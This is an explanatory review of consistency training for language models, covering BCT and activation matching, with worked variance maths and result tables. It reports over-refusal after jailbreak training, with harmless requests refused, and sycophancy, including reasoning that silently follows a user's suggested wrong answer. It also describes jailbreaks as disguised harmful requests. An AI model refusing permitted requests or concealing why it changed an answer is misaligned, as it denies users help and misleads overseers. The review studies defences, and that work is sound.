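# Reducing behavioural variance in language models by collapsing redundant pathways: the methods tried and their cost in capability

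## What is behavioural variance, and what would it mean to collapse redundant pathways?

Behavioural variance is how much a language model's answers differ across equivalent inputs, or across repeated attempts at the same input. A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and people mostly use it to answer questions and carry out requests. They expect two phrasings of a question to get the same answer, but quite often the answers differ. A typo, an extra line break or a passing remark about what the user believes can turn a right answer into a wrong one, although none of these changes what the right answer is.

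Researchers have been trying to train this variance away since at least 2022. Most of their methods, known as consistency training, reward a model for giving consistent answers to related inputs, usually without anyone supplying the correct answers. One possible cause of the variance is that a large network often has several internal routes by which the same information can reach the output, and different phrasings may activate different routes. If so, a model with fewer routes might behave more steadily. However, either outcome, fewer routes or steadier behaviour, can occur without the other.

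### One prompt, many possible answers

Given a prompt x, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. This process defines a distribution over whole responses, p(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x, and each response is one draw from it. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that researchers who run each prompt only once cannot tell a real difference between prompts from random variation between draws.

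A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely next token, and at higher settings it takes unlikely ones more often. Outputs can still vary at temperature 0, because graphics chips add numbers in varying order and the rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Two training runs of the same recipe from different random starting points will also produce models that disagree on some questions. Consistency training mostly doesn't target the rounding differences or the differences between training runs.

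Researchers also have to decide which prompts count as equivalent, and their definitions differ. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts any change that leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check whether a reader who never saw the original would arrive at the same answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is stricter. It also requires variants to share the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method, so two prompts are not equivalent if one requires a letter as the answer and the other requires a sentence.

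Remarks added to a prompt are harder to classify than rewordings, because only some of them should change the model's answer. "I think the answer is 14" should not change the answer to an arithmetic problem, but "I am allergic to penicillin" should change a recommendation of antibiotics.

### Wording variance and sampling variance

In one problem from Thakur and colleagues, John buys four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each, and the model has to work out how much he spends. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave the correct total of $22 for a plain rephrasing and for a version told as a short story. It failed when the same facts were presented as a list of variables and when they were set in a farmers' market.

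They asked each version once. Suppose instead that someone asked four wordings many times over, and found the model right with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 (these numbers are invented). Score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. Across the four wordings the average score is 0.75. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so a randomly chosen wording, answered once, has a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

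Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | w)] + Var(E[Y | w])

Here Y is the score, w is the wording, and E means an average. The term E[Var(Y | w)] is the variance due to sampling, calculated as the average variance within a wording, (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.175. The term Var(E[Y | w]) is the variance due to wording, calculated as the average squared distance of the four probabilities from their average, (0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0225) / 4 = 0.0125. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same identity to benchmark scores, with test questions in place of wordings.

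| Chance of a right answer on each wording | Wording variance | Sampling variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 on all four | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 on all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 on all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training moves all four wordings to 0.75, the variance due to wording disappears but the total variance doesn't change. This would look like a complete success in a study that measured only the effect of rewording, yet a user who asks once would get a wrong answer just as often as before. Even removing both kinds of variance wouldn't guarantee correct answers, because a model that is always wrong has neither.

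Many studies run at temperature 0 to remove sampling variance, which is reasonable but can hide a real difference between wordings or exaggerate a trivial one. If the answer is a single token, all four wordings above give the right answer at temperature 0, because each has a better than even chance of doing so, and the measured variance is zero. Suppose instead that two wordings have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 of giving the right answer, and a single wrong answer takes the rest. At temperature 0, the first gives the right answer and the second gives the wrong one, so the measured variance is 0.25, although the wording variance in the underlying probabilities is only 0.0025.

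### How much models vary

Early studies found that changing only the format of a prompt can cause large differences in a model's accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), summarises the main results. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, casing and spacing. The same year, Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and no sign that larger models in that family were steadier than smaller ones.

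Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, padding, added context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop within each kind of change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points on average to the worst word-level change (typos, split words, stray spaces) and only 0.4 to the worst paraphrase. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Changes to the prompt accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' scores and about half in most of the open-weight ones. Romanou and colleagues describe these shares as upper bounds; they ran each prompt only once, so the shares include some random variation from sampling.

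*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effects of wording and sampling on the same scale. It studies models that grade other models' output and uses Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. When judges received the same prompt five times, agreement was 0.89 near temperature 0 and 0.39 at temperature 0.7. Five rewordings of the instructions near temperature 0 gave an average of 0.40 in the results table, but 0.24 in the running text. Going by the table, rewording the instructions reduced agreement about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7. Human annotators working from the same rewordings agreed at 0.80.

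On open-ended tasks, whether sampling or the choice of prompt explains more of the variance depends on what is measured. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples each. Repeated sampling on one prompt explained 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the choice of prompt explained 4%. For originality, the choice of prompt explained 36% and sampling 11%. Half of the prompts changed the request substantially, for instance by adding an example or a creative persona, so the 36% is not variance across equivalent inputs.

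Phi-4, an open-weight model, scores 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in their original wording. Thakur and colleagues report that it scores 38.2% if a problem counts only when the model gets the original and every rewording right. Under this rule, even rare failures can lower the score sharply when there are many rewordings. A model that failed each of twenty rewordings 5% of the time, independently, would score about 36%. The 38.2% figure is therefore a fair description of the worst case but a poor guide to how the model does on a typical rewording.

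Much of the problem may also lie in the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. One was the usual automatic method, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. The other used a language model to judge whether the answer was correct in meaning. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when the language model judged the answers.

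That is a serious correction to the early headline numbers, but their own human check shows that the problem remains. Annotators found that all twelve templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions they examined, and on only 52% of a set of graduate-level science questions. A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change, because the gains cancel the losses. Sadrieh's measurements on four models fit this. The interaction between a particular phrasing and a particular example accounted for 54% of per-example variability, and one template was rarely best or worst throughout. The variance that remains in recent models seems to be mostly in individual questions, where averages do not show it.

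One can reduce behavioural variance without changing the model by asking a question several times, or in several wordings, and taking the majority answer. Such methods take 5 to 40 times as much computation, according to Thakur and colleagues, and Sadrieh notes that the sensitivity returns as soon as the averaging stops. Training is meant to reduce the sensitivity in the model itself, so that the extra computation is needed only once.

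### What a pathway is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. The running vector is called the residual stream. Some of the components in a layer are attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Others process each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

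Every component adds to the same running total, so researchers can follow a contribution from one part of the input to the output through a chain of heads and other components, called a pathway. A circuit is the smallest set of components found to account for a given behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase. Researchers usually test a component by switching it off and checking whether the behaviour continues. If it continues because another component supplies the same information, the first component was redundant for that behaviour.

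A toy case shows why redundancy and steadiness are different properties. In it, the score of the right answer is the sum of the contributions from two pathways, A and B. The evidence in the question is q, and the effect of an irrelevant remark is r.

- If A contributes q + r and B contributes q − r, the total is 2q. The remark has no effect, and the model has two pathways. Delete B and the total becomes q + r: fewer pathways, and now the remark matters.
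- If A contributes q + r and B contributes only q, deleting A leaves q. The model has fewer pathways and is also steadier.
- Starting from that same pair, training might instead shrink r to zero inside A. The model is steadier and has exactly as many pathways as before.

"Collapsing redundant pathways" can therefore mean that a difference between inputs no longer reaches the output, so that r drops out of the sum however many routes remain. It can also mean that the model has fewer internal routes overall, for example because it was retrained to be sparse, with most of its weights or attention connections at zero. Neither implies the other, so they need separate tests, such as comparing answers across rewordings for the first and counting active heads for the second. In the first toy case, a B that cancels the effect of one kind of remark may not cancel the effect of another.

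### The consistency objective and its empty solution

Consistency training works on the difference between inputs. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form as an expected distance:

L(θ) = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and x is a prompt. τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the prompt or sampling a response to it, such as two wordings, or the prompt with and without a remark. f is whatever the researcher compares, which may be the model's output or its internal state. d measures how far apart the two results are, and E averages over prompts and pairs of presentations. Training lowers L. For instance, bias-augmented consistency training fine-tunes a model to give the same response to a prompt with an added cue as it gave without the cue.

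A common choice for d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of answers it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example of the apples and oranges, the wordings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 give the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) over right and wrong. The divergence is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so it matters which of the two serves as the target. Researchers who want a symmetrical measure use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use both in one method.

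The choice of f determines which variance the training removes. If f is the whole distribution over answers, the loss reaches zero once every wording has a 0.75 probability of a correct answer, but sampling variance remains. If f is instead a single sampled answer, and d is 1 whenever two answers disagree, the loss measures how often answers disagree. When we draw two wordings independently, sample one answer from each, and treat all wrong answers as the same, the chance of disagreement is twice the total variance, or 0.375. Moving all four wordings to 0.75 does not change it. This loss falls only as the average probability approaches 0 or 1, so it pushes the model towards giving one answer every time. That may be welcome for arithmetic but probably isn't for a request for ten story ideas.

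Both versions have the same empty solution. Let the model reply "I don't know" to everything. Then f(x, τ₁) and f(x, τ₂) are identical for every prompt and every pair of presentations, so d is zero throughout. A distance cannot be negative, and zero is therefore the best possible score. Nothing in the objective mentions whether an answer is right or useful. Something else has to hold the model to the task, and the simplest arrangement is to minimise a sum:

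task loss + λ × consistency loss

The task loss might measure errors on labelled examples or how far the model has drifted from the original. The number λ sets how much accuracy can be lost in training to gain agreement.

Real training runs rarely end in a constant answer, but milder forms of the problem occur. Hejabi and colleagues discuss an earlier method, swarm distillation, that moves each wording's distribution towards the average across all wordings. In later tests, it raised consistency but lowered performance. The worked example suggests one way this can happen, since moving every wording to 0.75 helps the one at 0.6 but hurts the one at 0.9.

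### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most general argument for the approach in *Position*, a paper that sets out a viewpoint for other researchers to dispute. They argue that ordinary training misses some faults because it judges each response separately. For example, a model that shifts its answer to suit what the user seems to believe may produce responses that each look sensible, and the fault appears only when someone compares two of them. In their view, collecting more single examples does not address this problem directly.

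They distinguish two relations a model might have to respect. Under invariance, a change to the input, such as a paraphrase or an added opinion, should leave the output the same, so f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is the change. Under equivariance, a change to the input should produce a matching change in the output, so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change to the output that corresponds to g. For example, if a model learns that a statement is true, its verdict on a contradictory statement should become "false". A model that ignored the difference between the two statements would be consistent but wrong. Whoever builds the training pairs therefore has to know which relation applies to each pair, which is the equivalence problem again, and a mistake teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters.

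Their practical argument is that relations are easy to check. Deciding whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing the correct one, and a language model can do much of this checking. Researchers could also use one set of training tools for faults they now treat separately, such as sensitivity to paraphrase, bias by perceived race or gender, and deference to the user. This seems right, but it leaves open which of two disagreeing answers the model should settle on, and Africa and Mani point out that a model can be consistently deceptive as easily as consistently helpful.

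Pres and colleagues concede that a model might avoid contradiction by becoming overcautious, and they want an ordinary task objective alongside the consistency term "to prevent trivial solutions". They do not want models to be perfectly consistent. They also accept that the constraints could hurt capability on tasks that reward flexibility or attention to context, and they say that when consistency helps and when it produces harmful rigidity is an open empirical question.

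Researchers have looked for the price in several places:

- Accuracy on general tests may fall after training for something else, which the literature calls capability regression.
- Helpfulness may suffer. A model that learns to hold firm against disguised harmful requests may start declining harmless ones that resemble them, a fault known as over-refusal.
- Variety may shrink, so that repeated requests for ideas, stories or solutions return much the same thing.
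- Computation goes up, for generating extra responses, for running a frozen copy of the model alongside the one in training, or for retraining a network in sparse form.
- A network with fewer spare routes may have less to fall back on when one of them fails.
- Whatever the model already does steadily may become harder to change, including the things it does wrong.

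## How does training on a model's own clean answers work, and what does it cost?

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to answer a prompt containing an irrelevant remark the way it answered the same prompt without the remark. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCT to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. Researchers usually compare new consistency methods with it.

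### Making a training example

In one test question, a developer had two years from a widow's death to buy her land for $100,000. The farmhouse burned down, and the developer asked for $20,000 off when it bought the land. A court agreed, and the widow's estate appealed. The correct answer is C, that the developer pays the full price. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, chose C when given the question alone. When the user remarked before the question that A is usually right, GPT-3.5 restated the facts in six numbered steps and then answered A, without mentioning the remark.

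Turning a question like this into training data takes four steps:

1. Write the clean prompt, and a cued prompt that adds the user's remark.
2. Give the clean prompt to the untrained model and save its whole response, including the reasoning and the final "C".
3. Pair the saved response with the cued prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it sees the cued prompt.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With x₀ for the clean prompt, x for a cued prompt and y for the saved response, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the loss as

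L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x)

with the sum running over the cued versions of the prompt. A response is a string of tokens, so log p_θ(y | x) has one term per token. Training makes each token of the saved response more likely, given the cued prompt and the tokens before it.

This is a consistency loss of the kind described earlier, although it looks like plain imitation. If y is a random draw from the untrained model's distribution p₀, then for one cued prompt the average loss is

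E[ − log p_θ(y | x) ] = H( p₀(· | x₀) ) + KL( p₀(· | x₀) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

H is the entropy of the clean answers, a measure of how much they vary, and training cannot change it. The KL term reaches zero when the model gives each answer to the cued prompt the same probability it gave that answer on the clean prompt before training. As an invented example, suppose the untrained model picks C with probability 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.3 on the cued one. By this measure, the best result BCT can achieve is a probability of 0.8 on both prompts, which removes the effect of the remark but not the sampling variance. If the researchers instead save the response at temperature 0, the target is C every time, and training pushes the model towards a single answer. Africa and Mani use the full next-token probabilities on the clean prompt as the target instead of sampling answers.

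The saved responses are real answers and stay fixed during training, so BCT avoids the empty solution without a separate task loss, at least when the responses differ from one another. But nobody checks whether the responses are correct. If the model wrongly answers B to a clean prompt, BCT trains it to also answer B to the cued one. The loss doesn't measure the model's internal pathways either, so a fall in sycophancy is not evidence that training removed any of them.

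### The first results, on GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to resist one kind of cue, a user's suggestion of an answer. They had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and inserted them at different places in the prompt. Half the training data consisted of these examples, and the other half was ordinary instruction-following data. They tested the model on other question sets, using the trained cue and eight cues that were not in the training data.

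Their measure is the biased reasoning rate:

BRR = P(answer follows the cue | cued prompt) − P(same answer | clean prompt)

A model sometimes picks the suggested wrong answer even without the cue, so the biased reasoning rate is how often it picks that answer on cued prompts minus how often it does on clean ones. For GPT-3.5, these rates were 35.5% and 12.5%, a difference of 23 points. After BCT, the cued rate fell to 15.6%, which cut the difference by 86%, to about 3 points.

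Some of that reduction came from fine-tuning itself. A control model, fine-tuned on its own clean answers without any cues, had a rate of 16.5 points. The control matters more for the untrained cues, where the average rate was 42.5 points for the original model, 37.4 for the control and 26.6 after BCT. BCT therefore reduced the rate by 37% relative to the original model, but by only 29% relative to the control.

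The transfer was also very uneven. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, GPT-3.5 changed its answer 49.5% of the time before training and 17.0% after. When a black square marked the right option in the examples but a wrong one in the question, the model chose that wrong option 64.2% of the time before training and 33.7% after. BCT did little to reduce the effect of an irrelevant fact about one of the options (79.3% to 71.7%). It had no measurable effect on the bias from the order in which the model saw two texts it had to compare. Chua and colleagues note that BCT could not target order directly either, because every prompt has to list the options in some order and no clean version exists.

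The training also did not make answers more consistent when questions were reworded. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all ten paraphrases get the same answer. The entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 bits for both the control and the BCT model. Learning to ignore a user's opinion evidently did not teach GPT-3.5 to ignore irrelevant features of a prompt in general.

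BCT improved the reasoning as well as the final answer. The researchers read 971 responses without knowing which model had written each, and looked for reasoning that was coherent but adopted the answer suggested by a cue. Such reasoning would probably persuade a human checker. It made up 27.2% of responses from the original model, 21.9% from the control and 15.1% from the model trained with BCT.

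Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control scored 61.1%, so the cues probably didn't cause the drop. On MT-Bench, which tests instruction-following in conversation, the model scored about 8.4 out of 10, close to its earlier score.

The clearest loss was on tasks where the user wants something that looks like a mistake, such as repeating a text word for word with its errors. Accuracy there fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to disregard instructions that merely seem misleading. A version with only 2,000 BCT examples among 100,000 looks like a better trade-off, because it scored 49.9% on these tasks, level with the control, and still cut the biased reasoning rate on untrained cues by 34%.

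### Newer models: less sycophancy at little cost

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried BCT on models newer than GPT-3.5: four of Google's open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with its thinking mode off. They reused the earlier study's question sets but trained each model on its own saved responses. They made one pass through the data and changed only the attention layers. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. In separate runs, they trained the same models to resist disguised harmful requests.

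The table gives percentages for the model before and after BCT, in that order. The two middle columns come from the sycophancy runs and the last two from the harmful-request runs.

| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 → 61.7 | 61.0 → 61.6 | 54.4 → 2.1 | 95.2 → 92.2 |
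| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0 | 76.9 → 78.7 | 71.3 → 3.5 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 | 88.8 → 33.7 | 98.1 → 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 | 76.4 → 11.0 | 97.1 → 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 90.3 → 89.1 | 67.8 → 2.9 | 98.1 → 73.1 |

All five models became less sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues conclude that BCT did not harm MMLU accuracy, which rose slightly on the two 27B models. But there was probably a small real loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since its accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the confidence intervals barely overlap.

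The gains are also smaller than in the original study. Even a model unaffected by the user's suggestion would sometimes pick the suggested answer by chance. If Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it will match a wrong suggestion 13% of the time, so the best possible score in the first column is about 87%, not 100%. By this rough estimate, BCT removed between 30% and 45% of the above-chance agreement on the five models.

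### Disguised harmful requests and over-refusal

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that a model complies when it would refuse the plain version. Consistency training treats jailbreaks the same way as sycophancy, with the plain request as the clean prompt and the disguised one as the cued prompt. The model should refuse both. Irpan and colleagues disguised requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, in several ways. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, a model that complied with a plain request would learn to comply with the disguised version too.

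The success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, and from 47.2% to 8.4% on a second set, WildguardTest. Some of the disguises in these tests were new to the model.

But over-refusal rose sharply. After BCT, the model answered 73.1% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.1%. On XSTest, a similar set, the rate fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. The sets are small, with 105 and 86 requests, so the XSTest drop could be partly chance, but the WildJailbreak drop is far too large for that. Both sets consist of requests chosen to look suspicious, so these results don't imply that the model would refuse a quarter of everyday requests. The Gemma models' answer rates on WildJailbreak fell much less, by between 3 and 8 points.

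The over-refusal may come partly from the training data. In the sycophancy data, the saved responses answer many different questions, so the model has to read each question to reproduce them. In the jailbreak data, every saved response is a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not it contains a harmful request. This is a milder form of the empty solution, and nothing in the training set penalises it.

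The way the researchers chose their settings also contributed. They trained each model at several learning rates and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation sets:

F₁ = 2sh / (s + h)

Here s is the share of attacks that fail and h is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Averaged over the two test sets of each kind, BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash gives s = 0.943 and h = 0.755, so F₁ is 0.84. A hypothetical run with s = 0.75 and h = 0.90 would score 0.82, so the rule would rank it lower, although many developers would prefer it for a product whose users mostly ask harmless things. Irpan and colleagues say that some of their runs gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

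Their other reply is that developers normally add examples that pair harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect a suitable mixture to fix the over-refusal. This is plausible, since such examples would penalise a model for refusing everything that looks disguised. However, they didn't test it, so it is unknown how much of the protection would survive.

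Jailbreak training may also have reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's general knowledge, a possibility the paper does not discuss. In an appendix, the model's MMLU accuracy after this training is 85.4%, with no untrained figure for comparison. The untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, so if the test was the same, accuracy fell by about five points. The other two models in the appendix, both Gemma models, had no such drop.

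### Would other training targets do better?

BCT trains the model only on the response it should give, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a response it should avoid. For each cued prompt, Irpan and colleagues used the model's clean response as the preferred response and its existing response to the cued prompt as the rejected one. DPO then trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

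Irpan and colleagues also tested whether the target responses need to come from the model itself. Companies often reuse fine-tuning data that an older model wrote, because generating and checking new data takes work. Irpan and colleagues call such data stale and warn that the old responses may follow guidelines the developer has since changed, or may teach the new model to reason as badly as the old one.

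| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoids the wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| Stale responses | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |

DPO's effect on sycophancy varied between models. It was the best method on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, which avoided the wrong suggestion 72.0% of the time after DPO and 61.7% after BCT. But it made Gemini more sycophantic than it was without training, and the paper doesn't explain why. DPO often protected against jailbreaks at least as well as BCT, but usually with more over-refusal. For instance, Gemma 3 27B answered 76.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after DPO and 89.4% after BCT.

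The stale responses for the sycophancy runs came from GPT-3.5, and training on them cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Irpan, Turner and colleagues call the effect of such old data "catastrophic". GPT-3.5 had scored 67.9% on a sample of MMLU questions in the original BCT study, so Gemini seems to have learned to answer like its much weaker teacher. But Gemma 3 27B lost less than two points, and Gemma 2 27B lost nothing.

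In the jailbreak runs, the stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were different. Gemini trained on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted attacks somewhat less well than after BCT, but it answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests instead of 73.1%. For Gemma 3, the stale responses gave better protection than BCT but caused more over-refusal. ClearHarm attacks on the 4B model succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% after BCT.

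Irpan and colleagues suggest that a teacher one generation old may not be weak enough to do damage, and that the result may depend on how one measures capability. They consider over-refusal a better measure than MMLU of the harm from jailbreak training, but the models trained on stale refusals scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the BCT models in all three comparisons. Both suggestions are reasonable. Still, the strong evidence for fresh data comes mainly from one extreme pairing, and changing the teacher also changes the style of the answers and how often they are refusals. The argument about outdated guidelines doesn't depend on any of this, because if a developer changes how the model responds to clean prompts, newly generated BCT data will automatically reflect the change.

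### How far other groups could repeat the gains

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran BCT on five open-weight models and found much smaller benefits. On held-out cues, the biased reasoning rate fell by an average of only 22%, and on Qwen3-8B it rose slightly. The average success rate of ClearHarm attacks rose from 35% to 36%. On Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

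The two studies trained differently. Gautam and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA that takes little compute. For the jailbreak runs, filtering left them with between 65 and 175 harmful requests per model. LoRA alone cannot explain the weak result. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) also used it in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, with larger matrices and five to nine passes over 100 harmful requests. On three models, BCT cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from between 32% and 38% to 4% or less. Training all three took about 20 minutes in total on one graphics processor, but one model's score on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%.

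The runs that changed refusals least also did the least damage, while the heavier ones brought large gains and, on some models, serious damage. The models and data differ too much between the studies to prove that the strength of training is the cause. But that explanation would fit Irpan and colleagues' results on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where gentler settings gave up some safety and kept more of the helpfulness.

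## Does matching internal activations work better than matching outputs?

BCT trains a model on the words it should produce, without specifying the internal computation that produces them. Irpan and colleagues thought that training this computation directly might work much better, so they introduced activation consistency training (ACT). In their tests, ACT worked about as well as BCT against sycophancy but much less well against jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues later found that matching internal activations worked far better than BCT against sycophancy, but either didn't help with some other faults or made them worse.

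### Overwriting the effect of the cue

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check whether steadier activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a clean multiple-choice question and saved its residual stream activations at every layer. Then they ran it on the same question with a wrong suggestion added, replaced the new activations with the saved ones, and let the model write its answer without further patching.

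Patching every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided the wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, while patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%. The researchers attribute the difference to fuller patching leaving fewer computational pathways from the cue to the answer. Each answer token can attend to earlier tokens at every layer, so patching only layer 20 still lets the cue reach the answer through the layers below.

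The 86% is close to the ceiling of about 87% estimated earlier for this model, so full patching removed almost all of the cue's effect. How surprising this is depends on which tokens Irpan and colleagues patched, and their two accounts differ. According to the paper, they patched every token in the prompt, which would leave almost no trace of the cue, much like giving the model the clean prompt. According to their Alignment Forum post, they patched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The second account seems more likely, because they suggest in the paper that the model may still have attended to the cue while writing its answer.

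Patching is impractical as a defence because it requires the clean version of every prompt. It also does not change the weights, so the model can use every pathway again on the next prompt.

### The ACT loss

ACT trains the model to reach the patched state by itself. With x₀ for the clean prompt and x for the cued one, the loss is

L(θ) = E_{t,l} [ ‖ h_{θ,t,l}(x) − sg( h_{θ₀,t,l}(x₀) ) ‖² ]

- h_{θ,t,l}(x) is the residual stream vector at token t and layer l when the model in training reads the cued prompt.
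- h_{θ₀,t,l}(x₀) is the matching vector when the original model, with weights θ₀, reads the clean prompt.
- sg, for stop-gradient, marks the clean vector as a fixed target, so training can move only the cued vector.
- ‖ · ‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and E averages it over all layers and all compared tokens.

The fixed targets stop the model from minimising the loss by producing the same activations on every prompt, since those activations would miss nearly all the targets. ACT needs no saved responses because its loss covers only the prompt. Irpan and colleagues multiply the loss by 10⁻⁴ because they found that even small gradients from activations can change behaviour a lot. Africa and Mani use the same factor in their own version and mention activations with magnitudes of 100 to over 300.

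Training compares activations over the longest sequence of tokens that both prompts end with. If the cue comes first, this sequence is the question and its answer options. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so they cannot be compared. Any tokens before the cue need no training because a transformer processes text from left to right, so the cue cannot affect them. Irpan and colleagues first tried training on all token positions, but this was unstable.

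This restriction weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text after the request, since the shared ending may then be very short. Han and colleagues also list ACT's need for overlapping tokens and for access to the model's internals among its drawbacks. The need for overlapping tokens makes this form of ACT poorly suited to reworded questions, which may have few tokens in common.

After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided the wrong suggestion 64% of the time, which was less than half the improvement from patching. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 58.6%. Irpan and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the second half of the layers. The model then avoided the suggestion 60% of the time, and the harmonic mean of this score and MMLU accuracy was 0.600, compared with 0.612 when all the layers were trained. They conclude that the circuitry behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers.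 This evidence is weak because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly and training half the layers also leaves half as many weights to adjust.

### ACT compared with BCT

On the four Gemma models, ACT and BCT came within 2.5 points of each other at avoiding wrong suggestions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT barely changed that score (86.0% to 86.7%), while MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT did better on both measures.

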